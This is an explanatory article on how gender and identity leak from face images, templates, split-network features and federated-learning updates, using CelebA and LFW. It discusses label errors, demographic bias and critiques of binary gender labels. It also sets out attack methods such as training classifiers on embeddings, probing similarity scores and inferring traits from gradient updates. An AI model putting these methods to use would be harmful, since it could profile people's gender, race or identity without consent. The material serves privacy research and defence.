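# Inferring gender and identity from face images: how leakage is measured on CelebA and LFW

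## The two datasets and what can leak from a face

A photograph of a face contains information about the person in it, and so does much of the data that computers derive from it. Researchers in computer vision and biometrics study how much of that information a stranger can recover, usually using public collections of face images. Much of this work uses Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of news photographs released in 2007, and CelebA, a much larger set of celebrity photographs released in 2015.

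A stranger looking at a press photograph of a politician could try to judge which gender people would label the person as, who the person is, and whether anyone would recognise the politician in a blurred copy. Some of these questions can be answered without the others. For example, a passer-by who never follows politics will usually have an opinion about gender but not know the name. A computer can also turn the photograph into a file of numbers that no human would recognise as a picture of anybody, and that file may still be enough to find the politician's name or gender.

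### The terms

A classifier is a program trained on examples with known answers to sort new inputs into categories. A gender classifier takes a face image, or data computed from one, and outputs "male" or "female", the only two answers that the labels in these datasets allow.

Face recognition programs use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and embeddings of different people farther apart, so two photographs with nearby embeddings probably show the same person. A system that has to recognize people later, such as one at an office door, stores an embedding for each person, or a protected version of it, called a template.

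Embeddings from these networks tend to encode gender even though developers do not set out to record it. In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, the paper that introduced CelebA, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) trained a network to tell thousands of people apart, without attribute labels at that stage. Some of its internal units still responded to gender and others to race.

Sensitive attributes are traits that the person shown may not want others to infer, such as gender, age group and ethnicity. *FaceLinkGen* (2026), a study of what attackers can recover from protected face data, gives the usual reason for concern, which is that such traits enable unauthorized profiling and algorithmic discrimination. Attribute inference means predicting one of these traits from an image or from data computed from the image. The attacker is whoever attempts an inference, or the classifier they train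 to do it. Attackers need not break into anything, and in published experiments they are normally the researchers themselves. *A Responsible Face Recognition Approach for Small and Mid-Scale Systems* (2025) simulated attempts to extract gender from stored templates and from the decisions of recognition models, with LFW among the test sets.

Three more terms describe what an attacker can gain. Attribute leakage is how much better the attacker predicts an attribute with the released data than without it. Identity leakage is how well someone can match the released data to other images of the same person, even if the data doesn't look like a face. Visual re-identifiability is whether a person or a face-matching program can tell who appears in a released or reconstructed picture.

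### Labeled Faces in the Wild

Most face databases before LFW were made in studios and laboratories, where researchers controlled the pose and the light. For *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008) wanted photographs that had not been taken for face recognition. They started from an earlier collection of captioned news pictures, which *MegaFace* (2015), a later benchmark paper, traces to Yahoo News. They ran a standard face-finding program, the Viola-Jones detector, on every picture, then removed false detections and duplicates by hand and attached a name to each face. They then enlarged each detected region 2.2 times in both directions to include the whole head, and rescaled the crop to 250 by 250 pixels.

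LFW contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people. Of these people, 4,069 (71%) have only one image, while five have 1,140 in total, nearly 9% of the collection. George W. Bush has the most. Same-person pairs can come only from the 1,680 people with two or more images.

In the best-known LFW test, a program sees two photographs and must decide whether they show the same person. The test has 6,000 pairs in ten subsets. Researchers train on nine subsets and test on the tenth, repeat this until every subset has been used for testing, and average the ten results. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of attribute leakage from embeddings, counts 3,000 same-person and 3,000 different-person pairs, so random guessing scores 50%. Huang and colleagues also made the test subject-disjoint, meaning that nobody in the test pairs appears in the corresponding training pairs. A program therefore has to learn what distinguishes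 any two strangers, rather than what particular people look like. A separate set of 2,200 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs lets developers tune their programs without repeatedly using the main test.

The labels in Labeled Faces in the Wild are good but not perfect. The maintainers list a handful of wrong same-person pairs on the dataset's home page, including one that treats two men named Jim O'Brien as the same person. They leave the errors in place so that new results stay comparable with old ones. The original release gives only names, so researchers have to add gender labels for experiments on gender.

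### CelebA and LFWA

CelebA has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, according to *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the project page of MMLAB, the laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong that built it. The images come from CelebFaces+, an older collection of celebrity pictures gathered from the internet to train recognition networks. Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) state in *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* that CelebFaces+ and LFW have no person in common. This is convenient for privacy research because an attacker who trains on CelebA and tests on LFW is tested only on people absent from the training data.

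Liu and colleagues hired a professional labelling company to mark every image with five landmark points and 40 yes/no attributes. Some attributes describe accessories or expression ("Eyeglasses", "Smiling"), some describe hair or the shape of the face, and a few are matters of opinion, such as "Attractive". There is a "Male" attribute but no "Female" one, so researchers treat every image not marked "Male" as female. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, point out that the mark records how a face looked to someone else, not how the person identifies.

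The same company labelled all 13,233 LFW images with the same 40 attributes, and the result is called LFWA. Liu and colleagues used 6,263 of the images for training and the other 6,970 for testing. They report this split by number of images, but CelebA's by number of people, so anyone who needs a subject-disjoint test on LFWA would need to check that no name appears in both sets.

The original CelebA paper divides the images by person, and *Improving Facial Attribute Prediction using Semantic Segmentation* (2017) likewise reports no overlap of identities between the splits. Images of the first 8,000 people, about 160,000 pictures, train the neural networks. The original paper trained a second-stage classifier on images of the next 1,000 people, but later researchers mostly use them for validation (choosing settings before the final test). Images of the last 1,000 or so people form the test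 split. Some later papers mistakenly describe the split as random over images, which would put the same celebrities in both the training and test data.

Researchers can still create an overlap by ignoring the official files. *Semi-Adversarial Networks* (2017), an early attempt to hide gender in face images while keeping them usable for face matching, randomly splits CelebA into 162,079 training and 40,520 test images. The average celebrity has about twenty pictures, so a random four-to-one split puts roughly sixteen of them in the training set and four in the test set. Almost every test face then belongs to someone the gender classifier was trained on, and the classifier may partly be relying on memorized labels for those people instead of inferring gender from the image. The LFW images in the same study do not have this problem.

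### How many of the faces are labelled male

The two collections lean in opposite directions.

| What is counted | Labelled male | Total | Share male |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, all images | 84,434 | 202,599 | 41.7% |
| CelebA, training images | 68,261 | 162,770 | 41.9% |
| CelebA, validation images | 8,458 | 19,867 | 42.6% |
| CelebA, test images | 7,715 | 19,962 | 38.6% |
| LFW, images | 10,256 | 13,233 | 77.5% |
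| LFW, people | 4,272 | 5,749 | 74.3% |

The counts for CelebA's three splits come from *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit the internal representations of image models, and the total is their sum. The LFW image count comes from *Vision-based Human Gender Recognition* (2012), a survey. The count of people in LFW comes from *AFIF4* (2017), for which Afifi and Abdelhamed sorted the dataset by gender with automatic tools and then checked the result by hand three times. Together, the two LFW counts imply that each man appears about 2.4 times on average and each woman about twice, which is why the share of men is higher among images than among people. LFWA consists of the same photographs, so its share of men should also be close to 77%.

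These shares affect every accuracy figure from the two collections. A program that always answers "male" is right on 77.5% of LFW images and 38.6% of CelebA's test split. The share of men in CelebA's test split is about three percentage points lower than in its training split, so a figure for the whole of CelebA is slightly off for the test images, on which researchers report most results.

### Why privacy researchers use these collections

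To test whether a protection hides gender, a researcher needs images with gender labels, and to test whether it hides identity, at least two photographs labeled as the same person. Many collections have only one of these. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of 112 methods for removing identity from face images, lists the main evaluation sets with their labels. FFHQ, a set of 70,000 high-resolution faces, has neither names nor attributes. CASIA-WebFace has nearly half a million images with names only. AgeDB has names and gender for just 568 people, while CelebA has both kinds of label for more than ten thousand.

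*A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (2025) measured picture quality on a set of portraits without names, so it had to switch to CelebA to test whether a face-matching program could still recognise people after pixelization. The test used two images each of 100 people and compared the protected pictures with a gallery of clean ones.

Researchers also use these datasets for their variety of labels, which lets them test whether a template that reveals gender also reveals a beard, a hat or a smile. *Beyond Identity* (2020), a study of what face templates store besides identity, used CelebA with its 40 attributes and LFW with a separate set of up to 73.

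CelebA's terms limit it to non-commercial research. The laboratory does not own the photographs, and it releases the identity labels only on request.

### What celebrity and news photographs leave out

Park and He warn that CelebA's selection of celebrities, their styling and the conventions of publicity photography limit how far results carry over to other faces. *SwordBench* reports, for example, that 78% of the training images are labeled "Young", 4% "Gray Hair" and 5% "Blurry". Nearly half show lipstick and 38% show heavy makeup.

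Makeup matters especially for gender inference. Park and He find a correlation of −0.79 between "Wearing Lipstick" and "Male", where −1 would mean that the two labels never agree. A gender classifier could therefore score well on CelebA largely by detecting cosmetics, and its score doesn't show how well it would do on faces without makeup.

LFW has different gaps. Its maintainers say that it contains very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and relatively few women, and that many ethnicities are rare or missing. *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) cites an estimate that 83.5% of the faces are white. Because LFW has so few children, *Heterogeneous Face Attribute Estimation* (2017) added 2,466 images of children to make an extended set, LFW+.

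The way Huang and colleagues built LFW also limited the kinds of pictures in it. News editors seldom print badly lit portraits, and the Viola-Jones detector mostly finds faces that look towards the camera, so LFW has few side views and few faces seen from above or below, though such conditions are ordinary for a security camera on a ceiling. The different-person pairs in the main test are also easy, because random matching seldom puts two lookalikes together. Other researchers have since built a harder version with 3,000 pairs of similar-looking people.

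Some direct evidence suggests that results do not transfer well between datasets. Afifi and Abdelhamed trained a gender classifier on LFW that reached 96% accuracy on held-out LFW images but only 79% on Adience, a collection of pictures from Flickr albums. Liu and colleagues seem to have expected such a gap. Professional photographers took the pictures in CelebA and LFWA, so the team gathered another 3,876 that ordinary people had taken with their phones. They used these only to check whether their system could find the face.

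Fame distorts tests of identity. People can probably recognise a film star from a much poorer picture than they would need to recognise a stranger, and a recognition network trained on celebrity photographs may already have been trained on the people in CelebA. Both effects would make re-identification look easier than it is for private individuals. For groups that the photographs barely cover, such as children, the tests could make re-identification look either easier or harder than it is. LFW's maintainers say that they published it to help research on face verification and that it is too small to show that a commercial product has been thoroughly tested.

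## What the gender label records

A gender classifier tested on CelebA is counted as correct when its answer matches the label stored with the image, which is the "true" or "false" in CelebA's "Male" column. That label is only one of several things people mean by someone's gender. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither. Recorded sex is the entry on a birth certificate or passport. Perceived gender is what an observer concludes from a photograph.

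For most people all four agree, so the differences are easy to overlook. A trans woman, meaning a woman whom others classed as male at birth, may still have "M" on her passport. A labeller who sees one picture of her may take her for a woman but click the wrong box, so her label in the dataset is "Male". If a classifier then outputs "female", the output matches her identity and appearance but not her passport, and it counts as an error on the benchmark.

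Researchers train and score an attacker using only the stored labels, so a benchmark measures how well it predicts those labels. An attacker that predicts them well will probably also be right about most people's gender identity and the gender on their documents, but neither CelebA nor LFW contains the information needed to check.

Perceived gender also depends on the picture, so the same person could plausibly look male in one photograph and female in another. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) summarises sociological research in which people judged each other's gender partly from posture, dress and voice, then cited bodily features as the justification. Hair and clothes are still visible in a photograph, though the voice is missing. *Attention IoU* (2025) lists hair length among the unlabelled biases that researchers have found in CelebA.

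Park and He point out that CelebA's documentation gives little information about who assigned the labels, how they settled ambiguous cases or how consistently they worked. But Liu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the tags refer to the "dominant" face in each image, which leaves some room for error when a picture shows two people.

### How often the labels are wrong

In *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022), Lingenfelter and colleagues estimate that at least a third of CelebA's images have one or more incorrect labels. They conclude that classifiers struggle with many of the attributes because the labels are bad, not because the attributes are hard to predict. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) reports 15 mislabelled images in a random sample of 100 from CelebA, and notes that the "No Beard" tag is often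 missing where it should apply.

These figures are weak evidence about errors in the "Male" label, because every image has 40 labels. If each label had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about a third of the images would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33).

Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, checked the attributes separately. They had two people independently label 1,000 random CelebA images to see how far human judgements agree. They also searched the dataset for copies of the same photograph, using a face recognition network to propose pairs and then inspecting each pair by eye. They found 5,068 duplicate pairs, whose stored labels should be identical.

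In *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) used a simpler method. For each attribute, they showed three people 50 images with the label and 50 without it, then compared their answers with the dataset's labels.

| Check | "Male" | "Attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which two annotators disagreed, out of 1,000 (Wu and colleagues) | 23 | 377 |
| Duplicate pairs with conflicting stored labels, out of 5,068 (Wu and colleagues) | 12 | 482 |
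| Those conflicts as a share of what random labelling would produce (Wu and colleagues) | 0.5% | 19.3% |
| Agreement between stored labels and human evaluators (Terhörst and colleagues) | 100% | 81% |

"Male" had the most consistent stored labels of all 40 attributes in the duplicate test. The two annotators agreed about "High Cheekbones" no more often than they would by chance, disagreeing on 512 of the 1,000 images.

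Consistent labels can still be wrong, since a labeller may make the same mistake on both copies of a photograph. Wu and colleagues therefore had two people re-label a larger sample and discuss their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The consensus contradicted the dataset on one of the 563 images without the "Male" label (0.18%) and 21 of the 500 images with it (4.2%). Weighting these rates by the share of men in CelebA's test split gives an overall error of about 1.7%.

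The perfect score that Terhörst and colleagues found is compatible with an error rate of 4.2%, since a sample of 50 images labelled "Male" would then contain no mistakes about 12% of the time. The 4.2% may also be a little too high, because the annotators in the later audit saw only cropped faces, while the original annotators may have seen hair and clothing outside the crop. Wu and colleagues suggest this explanation for wrong labels on necklaces and neckties, and it might apply to gender too.

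Labels can also differ between photographs of the same person. Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, measured this on a scale from 0, when all of a person's images get the same answer, to 100, when the answers split evenly. Their classifier averaged 6.95 for "Male" on the people in CelebA's test split, which means about 3.5% of a typical person's images got the minority answer. They found the stored labels inconsistent too and proposed correcting them by giving each person a single label, such as the one the classifier was most confident about. That correction assumes that nobody's gender changes, but if a celebrity transitioned between two photographs, both original labels may be right.

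Some conflicts come from wrong names. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) reports that CelebA lists Jennifer Lopez and Jennifer Driver as one person. If the dataset merged a man and a woman this way, images under one identity would have different gender labels even though each label was correct.

For LFW, the error rate depends on which labels a researcher uses. Afifi and Abdelhamed checked theirs by hand. Another widely used set, with more than 70 attributes, comes from an automatic classifier. Terhörst and colleagues found that its "Male" labels agreed with their evaluators on only 89 of 100 images, and that nine of the 50 faces it did not class as male looked male to the evaluators. A study that uses this set measures how often its attacker agrees with an older classifier, not with human judgement. Because they distrusted the labels, Terhörst and colleagues discarded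 51.7% of the set's annotations, across all attributes, before training on the rest.

### What label errors do to a score

If 1% of the test labels are wrong, a classifier that always identifies perceived gender correctly will score 99%. With the error rates that Wu and colleagues found for "Male", that classifier would score about 98.3% on CelebA's test split. The system that Liu and colleagues published with the dataset already scored 98%, so differences of a few tenths of a point between later classifiers don't show that one identifies perceived gender more accurately.

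The flawless program would also appear biased. Its measured error rate would be 4.2% for men and 0.2% for women, purely because the wrong labels are mostly on images marked "Male".

Low scores suffer much less. If a classifier is right about perceived gender with probability *a*, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong regardless of what the classifier answers, its measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

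With 1% label error, a true accuracy of 60% is measured as 59.8%, and 50% is still measured as 50%. Such errors therefore hardly affect the result when a protection is supposed to reduce an attacker to guessing.

The formula fails if the labellers made consistent mistakes, because a classifier can learn them. Wu and colleagues showed this with "Mouth Slightly Open", for which they estimated that about 21% of the "false" labels were wrong. Four networks trained and tested on the original labels scored about 94%, but the same networks scored only 85% to 86% against corrected test labels. Networks trained and tested on corrected labels scored above 95%. The first set of networks had evidently learned the labellers' mistakes as well as how to recognise an open mouth. The "Male" labels contain far fewer errors, so the effect there must be much smaller, but it could lift a classifier slightly above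 the 98.3% that a flawless judge of perceived gender would get.

### Error rates by skin type and gender

An average can also hide large differences between groups of people. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known demonstration, tested three commercial gender classifiers in April and May 2017 on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave the definitive skin type for each person on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker". They based the gender labels on names, titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", and the photograph, so these labels are closer to a person's public gender than CelebA's are.

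| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the sample but 61% to 72% of the errors. To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments explained this, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where image quality was good and skin types varied most. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Skin colour may not be the whole cause. The researchers suggest that it could correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. None of the companies documented whether its product was meant to detect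 gender identity or biological sex.

The numbers in the table are historical. Park and He (2026) report that outside audits and the revisions that followed have reduced error rates for darker-skinned women. Low error rates can also leave out faces for which a system returns no result. When Terhörst and colleagues tested Microsoft's service on an older collection of controlled portraits, it was at least 99% accurate on gender, averaged over the two classes, but it returned no result for 85% of the profile views and 99% of those lit from the side.

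Some recent audits examine what the labels mean for each group as well as how often classifiers get them wrong. Park and He found that CelebA's "Attractive" label is more common on faces perceived as female, but that signs of ageing and masculine features reduce a woman's odds of receiving it much more than a man's. A classifier that reproduced this double standard exactly would be scored as perfectly accurate.

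### The objection to two categories

Keyes has a more basic objection to automatic gender recognition. The traditional view holds that gender is binary, that it never changes and that an observer can read it from the body. Trans and non-binary people contradict at least part of this view. Keyes examined 58 papers from leading computer vision and pattern recognition venues, published between 1995 and 2017, for these assumptions. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90% of the papers treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable. Of the papers specifically about gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physical.

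Scheuerman and colleagues (2019) likewise object that binary classification misdescribes trans and non-binary people. Neither label is correct for a non-binary person, so more training data or a better network would not help. Transgender people interviewed by researchers were overwhelmingly negative about the technology and doubted that software could recognise something as subjective as gender.

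Privacy researchers can reasonably reply that a test with two gender categories measures what an attacker would conclude. An advertiser who runs a gender classifier on leaked face data gets "male" or "female" and acts on that answer, whatever the person's gender identity is. Researchers can use the test without believing that the two categories describe people well.

This works for attackers who care how people look to others. It doesn't work when a paper reports that the attacker recovered people's *gender*, since the labels cannot support that claim, or when the attacker wants to find out who is trans. Somebody with access to passport records could compare each person's recorded sex with the gender a classifier infers from their face, and a mismatch might expose a trans person. Neither dataset records who is trans, so a benchmark score cannot measure how well such an attack would work or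 how much a protection would reduce it. If a company builds the tested classifier into a product, the two categories determine how the product treats people, as well as modeling what an attacker believes. Keyes found proposals for systems that would raise an alarm when someone of the "wrong" gender entered a bathroom.

### When the inference is wrong

According to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*, some ticket machines in Berlin once used gender recognition to give women a discount on International Women's Day. If such a machine classified a woman as a man with 99% confidence and charged her the full fare, the classification would reveal no true fact about her and would mislead anyone who relied on it about her gender. She would still pay more than other women, and might be embarrassed in front of a queue.

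A benchmark would score the machine's answer for her photograph against the stored label, though she pays the full fare whatever the label is. If a labeller had also taken her for a man, the answer would count as a successful attack and add to the measured leakage. If the labeller had taken her for a woman, the same answer would count as a failed attack and reduce the measured leakage.

A protection that makes gender classifiers give wrong answers will do well on a privacy test because it lowers the attacker's accuracy. But if someone keeps running a classifier on the protected images and acting on its output, more people will get the wrong treatment. Ignoring the less confident answers might not prevent this. Of the three companies in *Gender Shades*, only IBM supplied a confidence score. Its classifier misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women, yet its scores for that group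 mostly lay between about 0.75 and 1.

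## How gender is inferred from pictures, templates and model signals

An attacker can infer someone's gender from a photograph, from the face template stored by an office door lock, or from the numbers a phone sends to a server partway through analysing a picture. In each case, the inference is about the one face that was given to the system.

Other attackers have no data about any single photograph. Some see the updates that hospitals or phones exchange while training a model together, and others see only the finished model. They can learn facts about a collection of training photographs, such as whether most show men. If the model recognises particular people, they can also infer the gender of one of those people without having a picture of them.

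### From a picture

The most direct attack is to train a classifier on labelled photographs. For each training image *x*, a neural network computes one number, *f*(*x*), and a standard formula turns it into a probability that the image has the label "Male":

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*f*(*x*))).

The training program uses *p* and the stored label to compute a penalty, which is −log *p* for images labelled "Male" and −log(1 − *p*) for the rest. If *p* is 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 when the label is "Male" and 2.3 when it isn't, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes. The program then computes the gradient, which is a list of how steeply the penalty rises or falls as each of the network's internal settings, called weights, changes. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the penalty and repeats the process with the next small batch of images, usually many thousands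 of times. Afterwards the attacker runs the network once on a new face and answers "male" if *p* is above 0.5.

Liu and colleagues published a more elaborate version with CelebA. Their first network located the face. They trained the second to tell 8,000 celebrities apart, adjusted it with the attribute labels, and used it to convert the face into a list of features. For each attribute, a simple classifier then used these features to separate images with the label from those without it. The system averaged its predictions over several overlapping crops of the face.

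The system classified the "Male" attribute correctly on 98% of CelebA's test images and 94% of LFWA's. Always answering "male" would have scored about 77% on LFWA. An older system with hand-designed features scored 91% on CelebA and 84% on LFWA. The identity training improved accuracy even though it used no gender labels, since the system scored 94% on CelebA and 91% on LFWA without it.

Those scores are more than ten years old, and an attacker today can skip the training, because vision-language models can answer written questions about a picture. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) gave four such models images from Casual Conversations, two collections of videos of study participants, and asked them to choose each person's gender from a list.

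| Gender accuracy | Casual Conversations, version 1 | Casual Conversations, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemma 3n | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 95.4% | 48.8% |

The differences in the first column are small. Gemma 3n classified only five more of the 240 images (120 of women and 120 of men) correctly than Gemini did. All four models are small or built for speed, and larger ones may well do better. Phi-4 did no better than chance on the second collection, and the reason is unclear. Elobaid counted refusals as errors, but refusals and other unusable answers occurred only in the tests with audio, so they don't explain this result.

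An attacker with some labelled photographs can infer gender more accurately by training a classifier on a model's features than by asking the model. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the features that vision-language models compute from face images. For most of the models tested, including CLIP and LLaVA, the classifiers identified gender with around 99.9% accuracy, and no person appeared in both the training and test data. The faces came from the 568 people in AgeDB, so the result is weak evidence about unusual faces.

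Models refuse some questions about people in photographs. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked GPT and Gemini models whether the person shown was gay or straight, and both consistently refused on 150 images. Asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused 92% of the time and GPT 91%. Both would still edit photographs to make people look "gay" or "straight", although GPT declined 17% to 30% of these edits, depending on the collection.

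The makers of these models apparently treat gender as an ordinary part of describing a picture and sexual orientation as off limits. A model's refusal to infer a trait is therefore poor evidence that faces don't reveal it, and an attacker who is refused can train a classifier instead. Refusals can also lower benchmark scores. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) gave 28 models 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces, some about gender, and counted every unanswered question as wrong, even if content moderation had blocked the answer. Such cases may partly explain GPT-4o's overall score of 50%.

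### From a template

Gender ends up in templates because it helps a recognition network tell people apart. The features from which people judge gender usually stay the same across photographs of one person, even when lighting, pose and expression change. In a collection as mixed as CelebA, those features differ between photographs of two different people almost half the time. A unit that responds differently to men and women therefore helps the network do what it is trained to do, which is to separate pictures of different people but not pictures of the same person.

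This would explain the gender units that Liu and colleagues found after the identity training. To see what a unit responded to, they grouped face images by whether the unit's response was high, medium or low, then averaged the faces in each group. For one unit, the gender of the average face changed smoothly from one group to the next.

They also compared the network's layers. The last layer was the best source for traits that stay with a person, such as gender and race, but relatively weak for expressions, hats and sunglasses. This fits the explanation above, because training for identity tends to remove from the last layer anything that varies between photographs of one person. Templates come from the end of the network, so they are more useful for inferring gender than for detecting a smile.

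The numbers in a template have no labels, so the attacker needs a second classifier to interpret them. They collect photographs of people whose gender they know, run each one through the same recognition network, and train the classifier on the resulting templates and known genders. They then apply it to the template they have obtained. The classifier can be as simple as a linear one, which multiplies each number in the template by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "male" if the total is above a threshold. A simple classifier can work because the recognition network has already done the difficult part of turning pixels into features that are stable across lighting and pose.

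Labelled data for the second classifier is easy to find. *SEMASIA* (2026), a public dataset, contains the features that many image models compute from CelebA's pictures, together with all 40 attribute labels. An attacker could start training at once for any of those models, but would first have to run CelebA through any other recognition network, because two networks generally arrange their features differently.

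Liew and Takahashi (2020), in *FaceLeaks*, measured how few labelled examples an attacker needs. They trained a recognition network on 8,631 people, then used its 512-number embeddings to infer the gender of other people, half of them men and half women. A linear classifier needed about 30 labelled examples to do better than guessing, and its accuracy rose with more examples.

Liew and Takahashi then tested attackers who had no access to the embeddings. In one test, the attacker could only submit pairs of images to a face-matching service and read the similarity score. They chose 20 reference faces, ten of each gender, and compared the hidden face with all of them. The 20 scores work like a small template, presumably because a woman's face tends to be closer to the reference women's faces than to the men's. In this test, around 50 labelled examples were enough to beat guessing. With plenty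 of examples, scores against just two reference faces also beat guessing.

In another test, the service scored how confident it was that a picture showed each person on a fixed list. The hidden faces belonged to nobody on the list, but the scores still revealed something about gender with as few as five names on it. A company that keeps its templates secret but returns detailed scores may therefore still be leaking gender.

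### From features inside a network

Some applications split a neural network between a phone and a server. The phone runs the first part and sends only the resulting numbers, called internal features, so the photograph never leaves the phone. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) tested what someone who sees those features could learn from them. Their network classified gender, so its features were supposed to contain only that trait. The attacker tried to infer race or identity from them.

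One gender classifier was trained on UTKFace, a collection of over 23,000 faces labeled by gender and race, and another on 74,000 FaceScrub pictures of 500 people. Both networks reduced a face to 64 numbers before predicting gender. As with templates, the attacker runs photographs of people whose race or name is known through the gender classifier, then trains a second network to predict the race or name from the 64 numbers.

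On UTKFace, the attacker got race right for 62.18% of the test images, while always guessing the most common race would have been right for 42.52%. On FaceScrub, the attacker named the right person 33.65% of the time, compared with 1.42% for always guessing the person with the most pictures.

The second result is more striking, because gender explains little of it. Knowing the gender narrows down the candidates, but always naming the most photographed person of that gender could not score above 2.84%, because neither the most photographed man nor the most photographed woman accounts for more than 1.42% of the pictures. The other 30 or so percentage points must come from details in the features other than gender. The attacker had other photographs of the same 500 people, so the experiment doesn't show that the features would identify somebody for whom the attacker has no picture.

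Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then tried to infer race from the classifiers' features on a mixed test set. The attacker's accuracy was between 60.81% and 61.99%, almost as high as before. Because the training faces were all of one race, the networks can't have learned race as a shortcut to gender.

Song and Shmatikov conjecture that the explanation lies in the variety of the training data. They suggest that faces of hundreds of people are so varied that a network needs general-purpose features to sort them by gender, and that such features are useful for other tasks too. As evidence, they trained two classifiers on the same number of images, one with faces of 50 people and the other with faces of 500. The second classifier's features had moved further from their random starting point.

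### Censoring the features

One defence is to train the network so that its features do not contain the unwanted trait. Song and Shmatikov call this censoring and tried two methods. In adversarial training, a simulated attacker tries to infer the trait, and training penalises the network whenever the attacker succeeds. The information-theoretic method penalises the network for any information about the trait in its features, and separately for information about the image in general.

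They also tested an attacker who tries to undo the censoring. The attacker first trains an uncensored network to predict race or identity. The attacker then trains a converter that turns a photograph's censored features into something close to the features the uncensored network computes from the same photograph.

| Accuracy | Gender, UTKFace | Race, UTKFace | Gender, FaceScrub | Identity, FaceScrub |
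|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 52.27% | 42.52% | 53.53% | 1.42% |
| Uncensored features | 90.38% | 62.18% | 98.77% | 33.65% |
| Adversarial censoring | 90.15% | 53.28% | 97.90% | 30.23% |
| Adversarial censoring, then conversion | – | 59.38% | – | about 40% |
| Information-theoretic censoring | 88.15% | 53.30% | 97.66% | 10.61% |
| Information-theoretic censoring, then conversion | – | 54.31% | – | 16.40% |

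Adversarial censoring and the information-theoretic method both removed roughly half of the attacker's advantage on race, with little loss in the gender classifier's performance. Adversarial censoring barely reduced identity leakage. The information-theoretic method reduced it much more, but an attacker with the converter could still name the right person in about one case in six.

With the converter, the attacker identified more people from adversarially censored features than the simpler attack had identified from uncensored ones. The 33.65% is therefore the result of one attack, not an upper limit, and a more thorough attacker could have had more success against the uncensored features as well.

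Stronger censoring did not solve the problem. When Song and Shmatikov increased the adversarial penalty on FaceScrub, the gender classifier got worse, while the attacker's accuracy fell little or not at all. On UTKFace, the attacker's accuracy rose. Both methods also require the developer to name the trait in advance and to have training images that show it, so they would not help with the single-race classifiers.

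These experiments used small networks and images of only 50 by 50 pixels, so the exact percentages probably wouldn't carry over to current systems. However, the attack doesn't depend on the size of the network.

### From updates shared during training

In collaborative or federated learning, several hospitals or many phones train a model together without pooling their photographs. In each round, every participant downloads the current model, computes from its own images how the weights should change, and sends back only that update. This is partly meant to protect the images.

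Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, showed that a participant can use the updates to learn about the others' photographs. The reason lies in how training computes them. Suppose a layer of the network multiplies its input features *h* by weights *W* to produce an output *k*. If *E* is the penalty, the gradient for the weights is

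∂*E*/∂*W* = (∂*E*/∂*k*) · *h*.

The features *h* of the training images are one of the two factors, so anything the features record about a face can affect the update. The experiments on gender classifiers showed that features record much that is unrelated to the task.

To exploit this, the attacker joins the training as an ordinary participant. Suppose they want to know when another participant is using pictures of people in sunglasses. They compute the updates the current model would produce for their own photographs of people with and without sunglasses, in separate batches. They then train a classifier to tell the two kinds of update apart and apply it to the other participant's updates. In the experiments, training this classifier took less than a minute on average and needed no special hardware.

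Melis and colleagues report AUC, the probability that the attacker's classifier scores a random batch with the trait higher than a random batch without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Two participants trained a gender classifier on LFW, and one of them, the attacker, inferred the following traits of the people in the other's batches.

| Trait | AUC | Correlation with the gender label |
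|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.00 | −0.005 |
| Sunglasses | 1.00 | −0.025 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.94 | 0.157 |
| Asian | 0.93 | −0.018 |

The last column shows that these traits were almost unrelated to gender in the data. When the participants trained models for other tasks on LFW, such as detecting smiles or hair colour, the AUC for inferring race or eyewear was between 0.91 and 1.

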